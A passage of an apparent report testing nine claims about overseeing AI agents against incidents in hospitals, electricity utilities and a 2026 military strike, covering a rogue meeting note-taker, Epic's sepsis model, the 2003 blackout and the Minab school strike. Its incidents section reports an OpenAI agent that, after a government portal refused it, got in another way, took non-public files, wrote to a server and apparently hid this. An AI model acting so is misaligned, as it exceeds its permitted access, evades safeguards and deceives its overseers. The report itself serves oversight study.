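- The meeting's organiser could have removed the doctor from the list at any time in the 15 months after he left.
- The staff who handled his departure could have checked which invitations he still received. He was on the list under a personal email address, against hospital policy, so closing his hospital account would not have been enough.
- The host could have refused the tool entry if the meeting had used a virtual lobby, where the host approves each participant.
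- The doctors present could have questioned an unfamiliar name on the participant list, if the tool appeared there.
- The former doctor could have kept the tool away from an old work meeting, but the privacy training he completed in 2021 and 2022 did not cover AI.

None of them did. The hospital found out only because the tool emailed its summary to everyone, and Scassa presumes that one or more recipients reported it. If the tool had sent its notes only to its owner, the hospital might never have known. The letter doesn't give the time between the email and the first report, so the time to detection is unknown.

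The hospital kept the tool out of later meetings by cancelling its invitation, but had more difficulty recovering the information. Of the 65 people on the list, 53 confirmed that they had deleted the email or never received it, and the other 12 had apparently left the hospital. The hospital told the former doctor to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he didn't reply. The commissioner's office wrote that the hospital should have asked Otter.ai directly, and was still recommending that it do so 13 months after the meeting. Eighty-five days after the meeting, the hospital reported the breach and wrote to the five patients who were still alive.

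The hospital has since blocked AI note-takers on its own network, and it has a committee that oversees the AI tools it buys and uses. Neither measure is likely to prevent a repeat, because the tool belonged to someone who no longer worked there. The lobby that the commissioner's office recommended is a better remedy, because it works even if the hospital doesn't know which agents might try to join.

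### A sepsis alert that missed two-thirds of cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and a high enough score triggers an alert. A clinician decides whether to treat the patient, so the system is advisory.

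Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares the AUROC they found with the one Epic reported. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who doesn't, so guessing would achieve 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, while the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

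Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. With the alert threshold set at 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which only 843 involved sepsis. It therefore missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases, and about 88 percent of the flagged stays were false alarms. Clinicians gave most of the 843 patients antibiotics in time. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 flagged stays.

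Clinicians could ignore a false alert, but an agent that began treatment after every alert would have treated patients for sepsis they did not have in 6,128 stays, or about 19 a day.

Before Michigan checked the model, *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019) found it moderately accurate at a system of five hospitals, and better than the warning score they already used. Epic's own figures depended on how it defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic had used a definition based on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little use to patients or hospitals. A hospital that relies on a supplier's accuracy figure should therefore ask what the supplier counted as a correct answer.

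Nurses reported that the sepsis model was producing too many alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that daily alerts rose by 43 percent although hospitals had cut patient numbers by 35 percent. Alerts per patient therefore more than doubled.

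Nurses can notice such a rise because each false alert interrupts someone, but no alert goes off when the model misses a patient. To find missed patients, someone has to compare the model's scores with later diagnoses, as the Michigan researchers did. Their senior author, Karandeep Singh, also headed the health system's Clinical Intelligence Committee, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

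In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust with their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. It did better than the original at every site, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. But at thresholds that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases, 74 to 87 percent of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The threshold needed to catch that share ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts.

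The results of local tests also depend on how the hospital counts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the second version of the model had an AUROC of 0.86 when each hospital stay counted once and 0.62 when each prediction counted separately. Counted by prediction, it produced about 24 false alerts for every true one. The lower score is probably closer to the experience of a nurse who receives the alerts.

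In August 2025, four years after the Michigan results appeared, more than 100 organisations still used the original version. This isn't necessarily careless, since it may work tolerably well in some places. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 at the four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied, so a hospital can't know how well it works locally without testing it.

### A nurse who objected

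Staff at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Nevada prevented a mistake that began with an AI sepsis alert for a patient on dialysis, according to a press report summarised by the AI Incident Database (2026). Fluids are a common treatment for sepsis, but a nurse objected that they could dangerously overload this patient, whose kidneys could not clear them. A doctor stepped in and ordered a different treatment.

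The episode happened a few years before the report appeared in February 2026. The AI Incident Database lists the alert's developer as unknown, so the alert may or may not have come from Epic's model. The system was officially advisory, but an article in the database describes nurses who saw imperfect products become hospital policy. If a hospital's protocol requires staff to give fluids after every sepsis alert, a nurse who disagrees has to challenge the protocol as well as the alert.

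The nurse might have caught the mistake even if an agent had ordered the fluids, because someone still has to connect the drip. Many administrative agents can complete a task without a person performing a last physical step. When a scheduling agent cancels an appointment, for example, nobody has an obvious moment to object.

Staff also notice things that software misses. Anaesthesia staff at a Tennessee hospital saw that a nurse on duty was sleepy and slurring his words, and he later failed a drug test. *AI-powered medication management software used by hospitals often misses drug diversion* (Paone, 2026) reports that AI tools meant to detect staff who steal medicines often fail. Hospitals that buy such tools still need staff to watch for warning signs in their colleagues.

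### Incidents from 2025 and 2026

Agents have spread through hospitals faster than detailed accounts of their failures have. *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026) describes the extension of ECRI's reporting network to AI errors. The network may eventually supply better accounts, but for now the recent cases are either thinly documented or come from outside hospitals.

In 2025 a patient in London who did not have diabetes received an invitation to a screening for people with the condition. In *Fortune*, Nolan (2025) attributed the mistake to Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health. Annie's summary for the patient's medical record included diabetes, suspected heart disease and a hospital address that didn't exist. The patient realised something was wrong when he saw the notes.

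Annie seems to have written the summary but not sent the invitation, so it is closer to an advisory system than to an agent. The health service still acted on the false entry. NHS officials described the incident as a one-off human error. Someone may have failed to check the summary, but this explanation leaves out how many summaries that person had to check and how much time they had.

The Next Web's *Medical AI was meant to help* describes a lawsuit over a hospital AI tool, brought by someone who used to be a leader at the Mayo Clinic. The plaintiff alleges that the tool had an error rate of 67 percent and that people pushed it past its safeguards. A dozen nurses at Montefiore in New York say that AI software replaced them. The lawsuit could bear on the Independent checker and Authority claims, and the nurses' complaint on the Workload claim. Both are still allegations, but they may become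 more informative if courts or arbitrators examine them.

A more striking incident involved an agent that no health organisation was running. According to Brinsa, in June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching spending on medicines in Australia. A government statistics portal repeatedly refused its requests, so the agent found another way in, retrieved non-public files and wrote records to an internal server. Officials said the agent did not appear to have taken any personal data. Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*, adds that it appeared to try to hide what it had done.

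The Australian agent and the Ontario note-taker both belonged to outsiders. All nine claims concern how an organisation oversees its own agents, so none directly addresses the risk from outsiders' agents. A hospital also has to limit what those agents can access.

### Which hospitals test their AI?

The Michigan researchers discovered the sepsis model's weakness by testing it on local patients. In a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals, about 65 percent used predictive models, according to a study reported by the University of Minnesota. Of these, 61 percent had tested accuracy on their own data and 44 percent had tested for bias, Healthcare Dive reports.

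Testing was more common where hospitals had developed their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists the researchers' possible explanations for why some hospitals don't test, including cost, a lack of technical capacity and a belief that nobody requires it. These explanations fit the idea of slack from adoption research. A small independent hospital can buy the same sepsis model as a large university hospital, but may not have an analyst with a spare week to test it.

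The gap between independent hospitals and those in larger systems widened in 2024. In that year's survey, 71 percent of hospitals with predictive AI had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, up from 63 percent a year earlier. The figure rose from 66 to 76 percent in hospitals in larger systems but stayed just above 40 percent in independent ones. Only 38 percent of independent hospitals monitored all or most of their models after launch, compared with 62 percent of hospitals in larger systems.

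Three-quarters of hospitals in the 2024 survey said that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating their AI. This could mean that several experts examine each model, or that each expects another to do it. The survey did not measure how quickly hospitals discovered faults, so it can't show which is more common. The hospitals also reported on themselves, and someone who runs a hospital's technology may overstate how well the hospital tests it.

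Tests of predictive models may soon cover only a small part of what hospitals need to check. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed the 2025 survey wave, which covered 2,203 hospitals, and found that 77 percent used generative AI, up from 32 percent a year earlier. About a third used AI to write discharge summaries, and a similar share had chatbots for patients. A computer can compare sepsis alerts with later diagnoses, but checking whether a discharge summary leaves out something important usually requires a person, or a well-tested monitor, to compare it with the patient's record.

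### Agents that nobody approved

In September 2026 Imprivata, which sells software for controlling access to hospital systems, published a survey of 250 American health care leaders responsible for security or AI strategy. Bettelheim reports that 72 percent said people were deploying AI tools or agents without formal IT approval. Twenty-eight percent of the organisations already used agents routinely, and another 44 percent were piloting or testing them.

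As Brinsa explains, the 72 percent figure means that unapproved deployment happens at least occasionally in most of these organisations, not that 72 percent of deployments lack approval. It includes tools that are not agents, and the survey doesn't link any of them to an incident. Imprivata also has a commercial interest in the problem (its report ends with a product pitch), and it doesn't give a response rate. The survey is reasonable evidence that staff often bypass approval, but it doesn't reliably show how often.

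One result seems to count against naming an owner. Where a chief AI officer led AI strategy, 73 percent of organisations reported unapproved tools, compared with 54 percent where a chief information officer did and 44 percent where a chief information security officer did. Imprivata suggests that AI officers may find more of the existing unapproved tools, much as Edmondson's better-led hospital units detected more errors. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 72 percent, unless a chief AI officer led strategy in nearly every organisation or organisations with other leaders had unusually high rates. In any case, having an executive lead AI strategy is different from making one person answerable for each agent.

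The survey's questions about logins are more useful for oversight. In clinical work, 35 percent of organisations ran agents under identities delegated by clinicians, and another 46 percent used both delegated identities and separate software accounts. If an agent changes an order under a nurse's identity, the change may be logged as the nurse's, and an investigator could blame the wrong person. A hospital that needed to cut off the agent quickly might also have to lock out the nurse. A separate account for each agent would avoid both problems.

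Eighty-six percent of respondents were fairly confident that they could fully control what their agents did. They may be right about the agents they know of, but the programmers who handed in defective code were also confident, which is a reason not to rely on such answers.

### How the cases mark against the claims

Under the marking rule, a gap in the evidence counts as silence.

| Case | What the system did | Best source | Supports | Contradicts | Silent |
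|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario note-taker, 2024 | Joined, recorded and emailed without approval | Official letter | None | None | All nine |
| Epic sepsis model, 2018 onwards | Advised | Published studies | Independent checker, on missed patients | Independent checker, on excess alerts | The other eight |
| St. Rose sepsis alert, date uncertain | Advised | Press report | Skill, Warning route | None | The other seven |
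| London patient's record, 2025 | Wrote a false summary | Press report | None | None | All nine |

All the hospital cases that count for or against a claim involve advisory systems, and the only clear case of an agent provides no evidence on any of the nine claims. The cases therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the claims hold for agents, and whether the advisory cases support or contradict the claims is open to dispute.

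The Ontario case is not evidence for or against the Named owner claim. The note-taker was on no hospital register, and nobody at the hospital was answerable for it. But a register lists only the agents that a hospital knows about, so naming an owner for every registered agent would not have revealed this one. A regular search for unknown agents, which is a separate measure, might have helped.

It is harder to tell whether the incident supports the Rehearsed stop claim. The hospital left it to a former employee to request deletion of the recording, and a drill might have exposed this weakness. The commissioner's letter shows that the hospital's response was missing a step, but not whether staff had ever practised a response.

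The Epic case gives weak evidence both for and against the Independent checker claim. Researchers found the patients the system had missed, which ward staff could hardly have done, but nurses noticed the excess alerts without anyone paying them to look. Nobody knows how long the missed patients would have gone unnoticed without the researchers, whose data ended in October 2019 and whose results appeared in 2021. A hospital would want its own checkers to report much faster.

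The Epic case may also support the Warning route claim, since more than 100 organisations kept the original model after researchers published a warning that nobody was obliged to answer. But some of them may have read the study, tested the model and found that it worked well enough for their patients.

At St. Rose, the nurse's knowledge of dialysis patients supports the Skill claim. The case also counts as support for the Warning route claim, because the nurse objected during treatment and a doctor had to decide how to respond. A sceptic could reasonably say the case provides no evidence on either claim, because it rests on a press report and includes no comparison with a less experienced nurse or a slower route. The case provides no evidence for or against the Authority claim, because a doctor changed the treatment and the account does not establish whether the nurse alone could have refused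 to give the fluids.

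## Do incidents in electricity and water utilities bear the claims out?

The best-documented failure to oversee automation at a utility predates AI agents. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at an Ohio electricity company stopped working, and its control room did not notice for well over an hour. The blackout that began that afternoon affected an area with about 50 million people. The case is relevant to several of the nine claims, although the software only informed operators and took no action itself.

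### How close AI gets to the switches

Utilities mostly use AI for tasks other than live control. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and finding equipment problems early. The New York Power Authority has used AI to analyse drone data on vegetation, and National Grid uses a system called GridCARE to free up network capacity for large new customers. Utilities also use AI to model power cuts (King, 2026, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*) and to decide which equipment to maintain first (Wilden).

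These uses are advisory but can still affect safety. Overgrown trees caused the first major line failures in 2003, so an AI system that ranked the wrong trees for cutting could contribute to a blackout. The problem would take months to develop, though, and staff could inspect the trees themselves.

Operational technology is the equipment (such as pumps and circuit breakers) and software that run physical processes. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with agencies from six other countries, sorts AI uses by how close they are to the machinery. Predictive models typically work at the levels of sensors, controllers and control rooms, and language models in business systems, sometimes on data exported from the plant. CISA places agents in business systems too. Some modern controllers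 run small predictive models for live control tasks such as balancing loads.

AI agents may soon be more directly involved in running the grid. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Energy Department's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

### What a lack of reported faults can mean

Public material on AI in utilities discusses risks much more than accidents. CISA illustrates its advice with a fictional generator, and The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) describes regulators' worries about privacy and fabricated output but no actual fault.

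The lack of public reports is weak evidence that faults are rare. Suppose utilities' agents caused five faults last year and each had a one in ten chance of becoming public. The chance that none became public would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. With 20 faults, it would still be about 12 percent. A utility might also record an agent's mistake as an equipment failure or a human error.

The lack of reported incidents could equally mean that there have been no serious faults, since few agents seem to be used in live control. It can't show that oversight works, because a utility that monitors its agents poorly will also record few faults.

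### The alarms that stopped in 2003

The Ohio utility FirstEnergy relied on computer alarms to alert its operators when a line failed or a reading passed a safe limit. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the afternoon from phone transcripts, equipment records and interviews.

FirstEnergy's operators received their last valid alarm at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up behind it. Most of the control system still collected correct readings, so operators could have checked the grid by going through their screens one at a time. But they had no reason to, because FirstEnergy had no alarm for a failure of the alarm program, and they would also have seen no alarms if the grid were healthy.

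The table lists the main events. AEP was a neighbouring utility, and MISO was the regional body that coordinated reliability for FirstEnergy and other companies.

| Time | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm program stalls | Probably nobody |
| 14:27 | A line shared with AEP fails briefly | AEP, which phones FirstEnergy at 14:32 |
| 14:41 to 14:54 | The main alarm server fails, then its backup | FirstEnergy's IT staff, through automatic pages |
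| 15:05 | The first major line touches a tree and stays off | Nobody, because MISO's staff miss the signal |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server | IT staff, who think they have fixed the problem |
| 15:32 | A second major line touches a tree | A tree-trimming crew working nearby |
| 15:41 | The line shared with AEP fails for good | AEP, which phones at 15:45 |
| 15:42 | An operator tells IT staff that nothing is updating | The operator and the IT staff |
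| 16:06 | A fourth major line fails and the blackout starts to spread | Control rooms across the region |

According to these times, the alarms were out for 88 minutes before an operator reported a problem. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the North American electricity industry's reliability body, puts the delay at more than 90 minutes. One operator's log has an entry at 14:14 about the loss of alarms, but the operator may have added it later.

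The IT staff had the best chance to shorten the delay. They would have known that losing both servers meant losing the alarms, yet the Task Force found no sign that they told the control room when they began the repair or when they finished. At 15:08, their checks confirmed that every program was running, including the alarm program, which was still frozen. Nobody asked the operators whether alarms were arriving.

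If the IT staff had phoned the control room at 14:54, operators would have had 72 minutes before the critical line failed, instead of the 24 they had from 15:42. The call would also have come 11 minutes before the first major line failed.

The alarm failure was only part of the problem. FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its lines, had not properly studied its network's weaknesses, and did not routinely simulate what would happen if another line failed. With working alarms, operators would have known about each failure, but not necessarily what to do next.

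### Why the phone calls didn't help

FirstEnergy's operators were using their broken alarm system to judge whether warnings about the grid were true. When AEP first phoned, 18 minutes after the alarms stopped, they had seen no sign of a fault and did not follow up. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from equipment at the site, and an operator replied that there had been no alarms, so there was no problem.

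FirstEnergy's staff received more calls. The operator of the Perry nuclear plant reported a spike on its main transformer and said, "I know something ain't right." At 15:36, MISO phoned about an overload that would occur if a particular line failed, unaware that the line had already failed. At 15:56, another regional coordinator warned them about the line that would fail ten minutes later. By then the staff knew that their computers were in trouble, but they suggested that "AEP must have lost some major stuff."

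This looks careless in hindsight, but some of the warnings were confusing. At 15:20, AEP's own staff dismissed one of their readings as a "fluke". The tree-trimming crew reported the wrong line, and an operator who checked that line found it was carrying power.

No single call explained the whole situation, so operators needed to combine what they learned from each. The Task Force considers their failure to share information the most critical factor in the delay. One operator worked across the hall from the others, each kept a separate handwritten log, and FirstEnergy had no systematic briefing at shift changes. Emergency training, including how to recognise bad data, was also rare. The company could have fixed most of these problems cheaply, without replacing any software.

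NERC notes that no specific procedure required FirstEnergy to tell MISO when it lost a critical control-room function. MISO's own model of the grid was missing a line failure in another utility's area and did not work properly for much of the afternoon.

### The right to cut off customers

Operators can protect an overloaded grid by cutting off some customers, which engineers call shedding load. Industry rules in 2003 gave operators the authority and the responsibility to do this. The Task Force's modelling suggests that cutting 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before 16:06 would have prevented the wider blackout. The blackout affected 61,800 megawatts, about 41 times as much.

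FirstEnergy's operators did not try, and for most of the afternoon they didn't know they needed to. At about 15:45 the shift supervisor told a manager that they seemed to be losing the system, but the company still declared no emergency in the remaining 20 minutes.

FirstEnergy's operators also lacked practice and equipment. They held industry certificates, but the certification covered basic operations and little about emergencies. They had learned mainly on the job, had never experienced a major disturbance and had no simulator training. They had permission to cut off customers, but few of the breakers for doing so had remote controls, and the company's plan for rotating power cuts required staff to go out and switch groups of customers by hand.

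MISO's authority was less clear because FirstEnergy had not signed the agreement that would have given MISO formal power over it. The Task Force concluded that MISO should have issued instructions anyway, but MISO's staff would first have had to understand the danger.

### What would differ with an AI agent

The alarm software caused harm by no longer issuing alarms. A grid agent could fail in the same way and could also switch the wrong line, so its operators would have to watch for both kinds of failure.

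FirstEnergy had one system that acted without a person starting each step. It followed fixed rules to adjust power plants' output to match demand. It stopped when both servers failed at 14:54, and a backup controller took over from 15:00 to 15:09. The Task Force found no apparent harm from the interruption. A grid agent would need a similar fallback that doesn't depend on the agent's own servers.

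The alarm backup worked much less well. When the main server failed, the stalled alarm program moved to the second server, which failed 13 minutes later. Two copies of the same AI agent could also fail together, because both may misread the same unusual event. A separate, simpler check would give better protection. For example, a program could send a test alarm every minute and alert the control room by another route if the test alarm didn't appear.

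An agent's failure might also be harder to recognise. The frozen alarm program produced no alarms, and the loss of both servers made many of the control room's paper charts print flat lines. A language-model agent working from the same frozen data could keep writing fluent reports that the grid was stable. Operators who asked it whether everything was all right would repeat FirstEnergy's mistake of relying on the broken system to check itself.

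Finally, nobody had to worry about switching off the alarms, but operators overseeing a grid agent would need to know which of its steps they can safely interrupt.

### Do existing staffing rules cover agents?

Electricity is unusual in having rules about who may work in a control room. After the blackout, the Task Force called for mandatory reliability rules with substantial penalties, and Congress provided for these in 2005. The standards require the operators who run the high-voltage grid in real time to be certified.

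US nuclear regulations also set minimum crews. A single running reactor has long required at least two senior operators and two other operators on shift, all licensed. Generally, only licensed people may handle its controls.

These rules cover the people around an agent better than the agent itself. A certificate shows that someone understands the grid, which should help them spot an agent's mistakes. But it doesn't show that they can follow an agent that makes 200 switching decisions an hour, and a utility could put one certified operator in charge of it without obviously breaking the certification rule. Minimum crew rules have a similar weakness, because the required number of operators doesn't rise when they have to check an agent as well as run a reactor.

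The nuclear rule on handling controls is harder to interpret. Reactors already have automatic systems that can shut them down, so the rule evidently allows some automation. But it may not allow an agent to choose how much power to produce, so a plant should settle this with its regulator before installing one.

The right to shed load extends more easily to AI agents. An operator who may cut off part of a city without asking permission should also be able to switch off an agent. A utility should still put this authority in writing and, given what happened in Ohio, make sure the switch works from the control room.

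### New York asks what utilities are running

In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to submit AI inventories by mid-November. Utilities must also report on their AI twice a year, according to The News International, which describes the requirement as one of the first of its kind in the country. They must state what they use AI for and whether it is classical machine learning or generative AI. They must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with accepted frameworks for governing AI. National Grid said it would provide its inventory and pointed to its existing policies on customer data and regulation.

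Utility Dive reports that the commission's concerns include hallucinations, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". An inventory won't prevent these, but if the reports listed each system's owner, checkers and known faults, researchers could compare the deployments that failed with those that went well.

Two reports a year are too few to catch a fault early, so daily monitoring would remain the utility's job.

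The expert Wilden quotes thinks most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had done. In its inquiry, the Task Force could time FirstEnergy's line failures to the second and quote its operators' phone calls. If the expert is right and an agent had been running the grid, investigators might have known when each line failed but not why the agent had acted.

### What official guidance recommends

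CISA recommends keeping an inventory of AI components and logging their decisions under an identity separate from those of staff and ordinary machines. It also advises utilities to set thresholds at which a process returns to conventional automation or manual control. Staff should keep their manual skills and learn to check AI output against other evidence, such as a voltage reading or a machine's vibration. This habit would have helped FirstEnergy's operators, whose other evidence came from phone calls.

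The guidance says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" and that utilities should limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved. It warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and that AI can couple actions more tightly and so increase the risk of cascading failures, which was Perrow's concern. Human involvement helps only if the process pauses long enough for the person to act, so CISA suggests building in points for human intervention, triggered by safety limits or by readings from other sensors.

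CISA recommends that utilities' contracts with suppliers spell out a product's AI features and let the utility switch them off under specified conditions. It also recommends that suppliers disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Such a contract would help a utility find faults early, provided the supplier complied.

CISA's fictional example is less helpful. In it, an AI system predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and the company judges success by a 25 percent cut in downtime, a 15 percent cut in maintenance costs and a 10 percent improvement in equipment effectiveness. The example also requires false alarms to be rare. But its measures of success track the system's benefits, so a utility that copied them would still not know how many of the system's errors its staff had caught.

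### How the blackout marks against the claims

The 2003 blackout is the only utility case here with enough evidence to assess the claims, so the table lists its results claim by claim. The official source is strong, but the alarm software was closer to an advisory system than to an agent.

| Claim | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Silent | Operators had too few alarms, not too many to check |
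| Skill | Silent | The evidence doesn't compare operators who had practised without alarms with those who hadn't |
| Independent checker | Silent | MISO was watching the grid from outside, but with faulty tools |
| Named owner | Silent | The evidence doesn't establish whether one person was answerable for the alarms |
| Authority | Contradicts | Operators had authority to cut off customers and did not use it |
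| Supplier | Silent | The evidence doesn't show what the supplier's contract required |
| Warning route | Supports and contradicts | Automatic pages reached only IT staff, but phone calls reached operators and changed little |
| Rehearsed stop | Supports | Operators had not practised for such an emergency and took no effective action once they recognised it |
| Near-miss | Supports | The alarms had failed before, and FirstEnergy still had no warning of their loss |

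The Warning route claim fits the phone calls poorly. The calls reached the control room, where people made the decisions, and someone had to answer them. But replying was easy, and operators could dismiss a warning by pointing out that they had received no alarms. The claim might fit better with an added requirement that whoever receives a warning check it against a separate source before dismissing it.

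The evidence against the Authority claim is weaker than it looks, because 88 of the 112 minutes between the alarm failure and the spread of the blackout had passed before an operator reported the computer problem. The last 20 minutes count more heavily against the claim, but the shortage of remote switches could also explain why no one acted.

FirstEnergy could dispute the Near-miss mark. It told investigators that the alarms had never failed in this way before, and it had already decided to replace the system. But one employee said that both servers had been down together before, and that the main concern then was losing new alarms. An alert for missing alarms would have helped whatever caused the failure.

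Those earlier failures would also be the best comparison. If FirstEnergy's operators noticed them within minutes, with the same training and separate logs, then poor training and communication would explain less of the delay in 2003. The Task Force records the failures, but not how long operators took to notice each one.

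## Do incidents in defence bear the claims out?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a British group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. According to people who spoke to CNN, military databases carried warnings before the strike that the target information was too old to use, and commanders went ahead anyway. This differs from the Ohio case, where operators never received the alarms they needed.

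### A fence that the target list missed

The intended target was a Revolutionary Guard base next to the school. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (Yuan, 2026) summarises CNN's findings for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. In a satellite image from 2013, the school and the base share one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from December 2025 shows people playing in the schoolyard. Anyone who compared the target's entry with a recent image would have had a good chance of noticing the mistake.

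The US military's two target databases, MIDB and MARS, both displayed alerts that staff had to update the information on Iranian targets before using it. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), these alerts were part of the platform staff use to develop targets. CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency".

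Yuan adds that Pentagon leaders pressed officers for targets in the last days before the war and for weeks afterwards. Analysts therefore began with mobile targets that directly threatened American forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many lower-priority targets kept their old entries, some of them ten years out of date.

This order makes sense for protecting American troops, but it neglects the targets most likely to have changed use. It also leaves until last the work that staff could have done first. A launcher's position is only useful if it is recent, but buildings don't move, so the government that planned the war could have had staff check them weeks earlier. If 1,000 fixed targets each needed an hour of checking, 12 analysts doing six hours of careful work a day could finish in two weeks.

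People may override such warnings because doing so usually causes no visible harm. If one outdated entry in 200 hid a school or a clinic, a commander who ignored 200 warnings would be right 199 times. Checking all 200 at an hour each would take 200 hours, which is very little compared with the deaths of 157 people.

Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that old imagery is common in military operations, but that an image is only the first step in confirming a target. Human Rights Watch argues in *Iran* (2026) that relying on outdated intelligence was a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require.

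### What officials have confirmed

Most of this account comes from anonymous sources. The table compares its main statements with what the US government has said publicly.

| Statement | Who made it | Public position |
|---|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school | Unnamed officials, citing a preliminary military assessment | The attack "correlated" with US strikes on a nearby base |
| The target information was out of date | Unnamed officials, to several news organisations | President Trump called it "possible" |
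| Commanders bypassed database warnings | Unnamed sources, to CNN | None beyond "the investigation is ongoing" |
| Staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI contributed | Unnamed officials, to Bloomberg | None published |

The first two statements are the best supported, because several news organisations reported them separately. Michigan Public (2026) published an account of the preliminary assessment in March. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* did too, and added that investigators did not yet fully understand how the old data had reached Central Command, the headquarters running the war. The statement about the bypassed warnings comes only from CNN's sources.

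The military seems to have discovered the error quickly. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that something had struck the school. Learning from the error took much longer. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* describes a three-stage review that normally follows a notable strike. Analysts completed the first two stages within a week, and these indicated that the United States was responsible. By early July nobody had ordered the third, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency usually examines all the relevant imagery and intelligence.

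A US official told CNN that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time, but one of CNN's sources said they could have. The investigators submitted their findings in April, and the official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and needed further examination. Meanwhile, according to CNN's sources, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews. If so, commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could not use that information to avoid a similar mistake.

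The Minab school report does not seem to have been released by early December. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) covered the Pentagon's plan to withhold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, adds that the report had been nearly finished for months.

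### How far is AI's part established?

American forces used AI in the campaign, including the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose targets. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command also used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven. None of this shows that either system had anything to do with the school.

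Accounts conflict on whether AI played a part in the strike. Central Command declined to comment on the question when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) published a report on the strike in March. Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that later that month, former military officials and others told the news site Semafor that people, not AI, had made the mistake.

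Bloomberg's September investigation, which cited officials involved in the unpublished review, suggested instead that AI had contributed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that the investigation listed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI as contributing causes. Vedomosti's Russian summary, *Bloomberg* (2026), also includes excessive trust in AI. Erfan's headline overstates this, since the Pentagon has published no conclusion and AI was one cause among several.

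The two accounts may describe the same event. If an AI system passed on an outdated entry unchanged, and analysts trusted the result because checking would have taken hours, one official could call that human error and another over-reliance. This would also fit the view of former officials quoted by O'Connor that the systems largely worked as programmed, while the people using them may have been unable to keep up. But nobody has publicly shown what the software displayed about the school, or whether it repeated the databases' warnings.

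On the available evidence, the software was advisory, because people approved the strike. An AI agent that assembled target lists could stop when it reached an outdated entry, much as Penn Medicine's alert almost completely blocked a risky prescription. But leaders in a hurry could also let the agent clear such warnings itself, and then no person would see them.

### Fewer people to check

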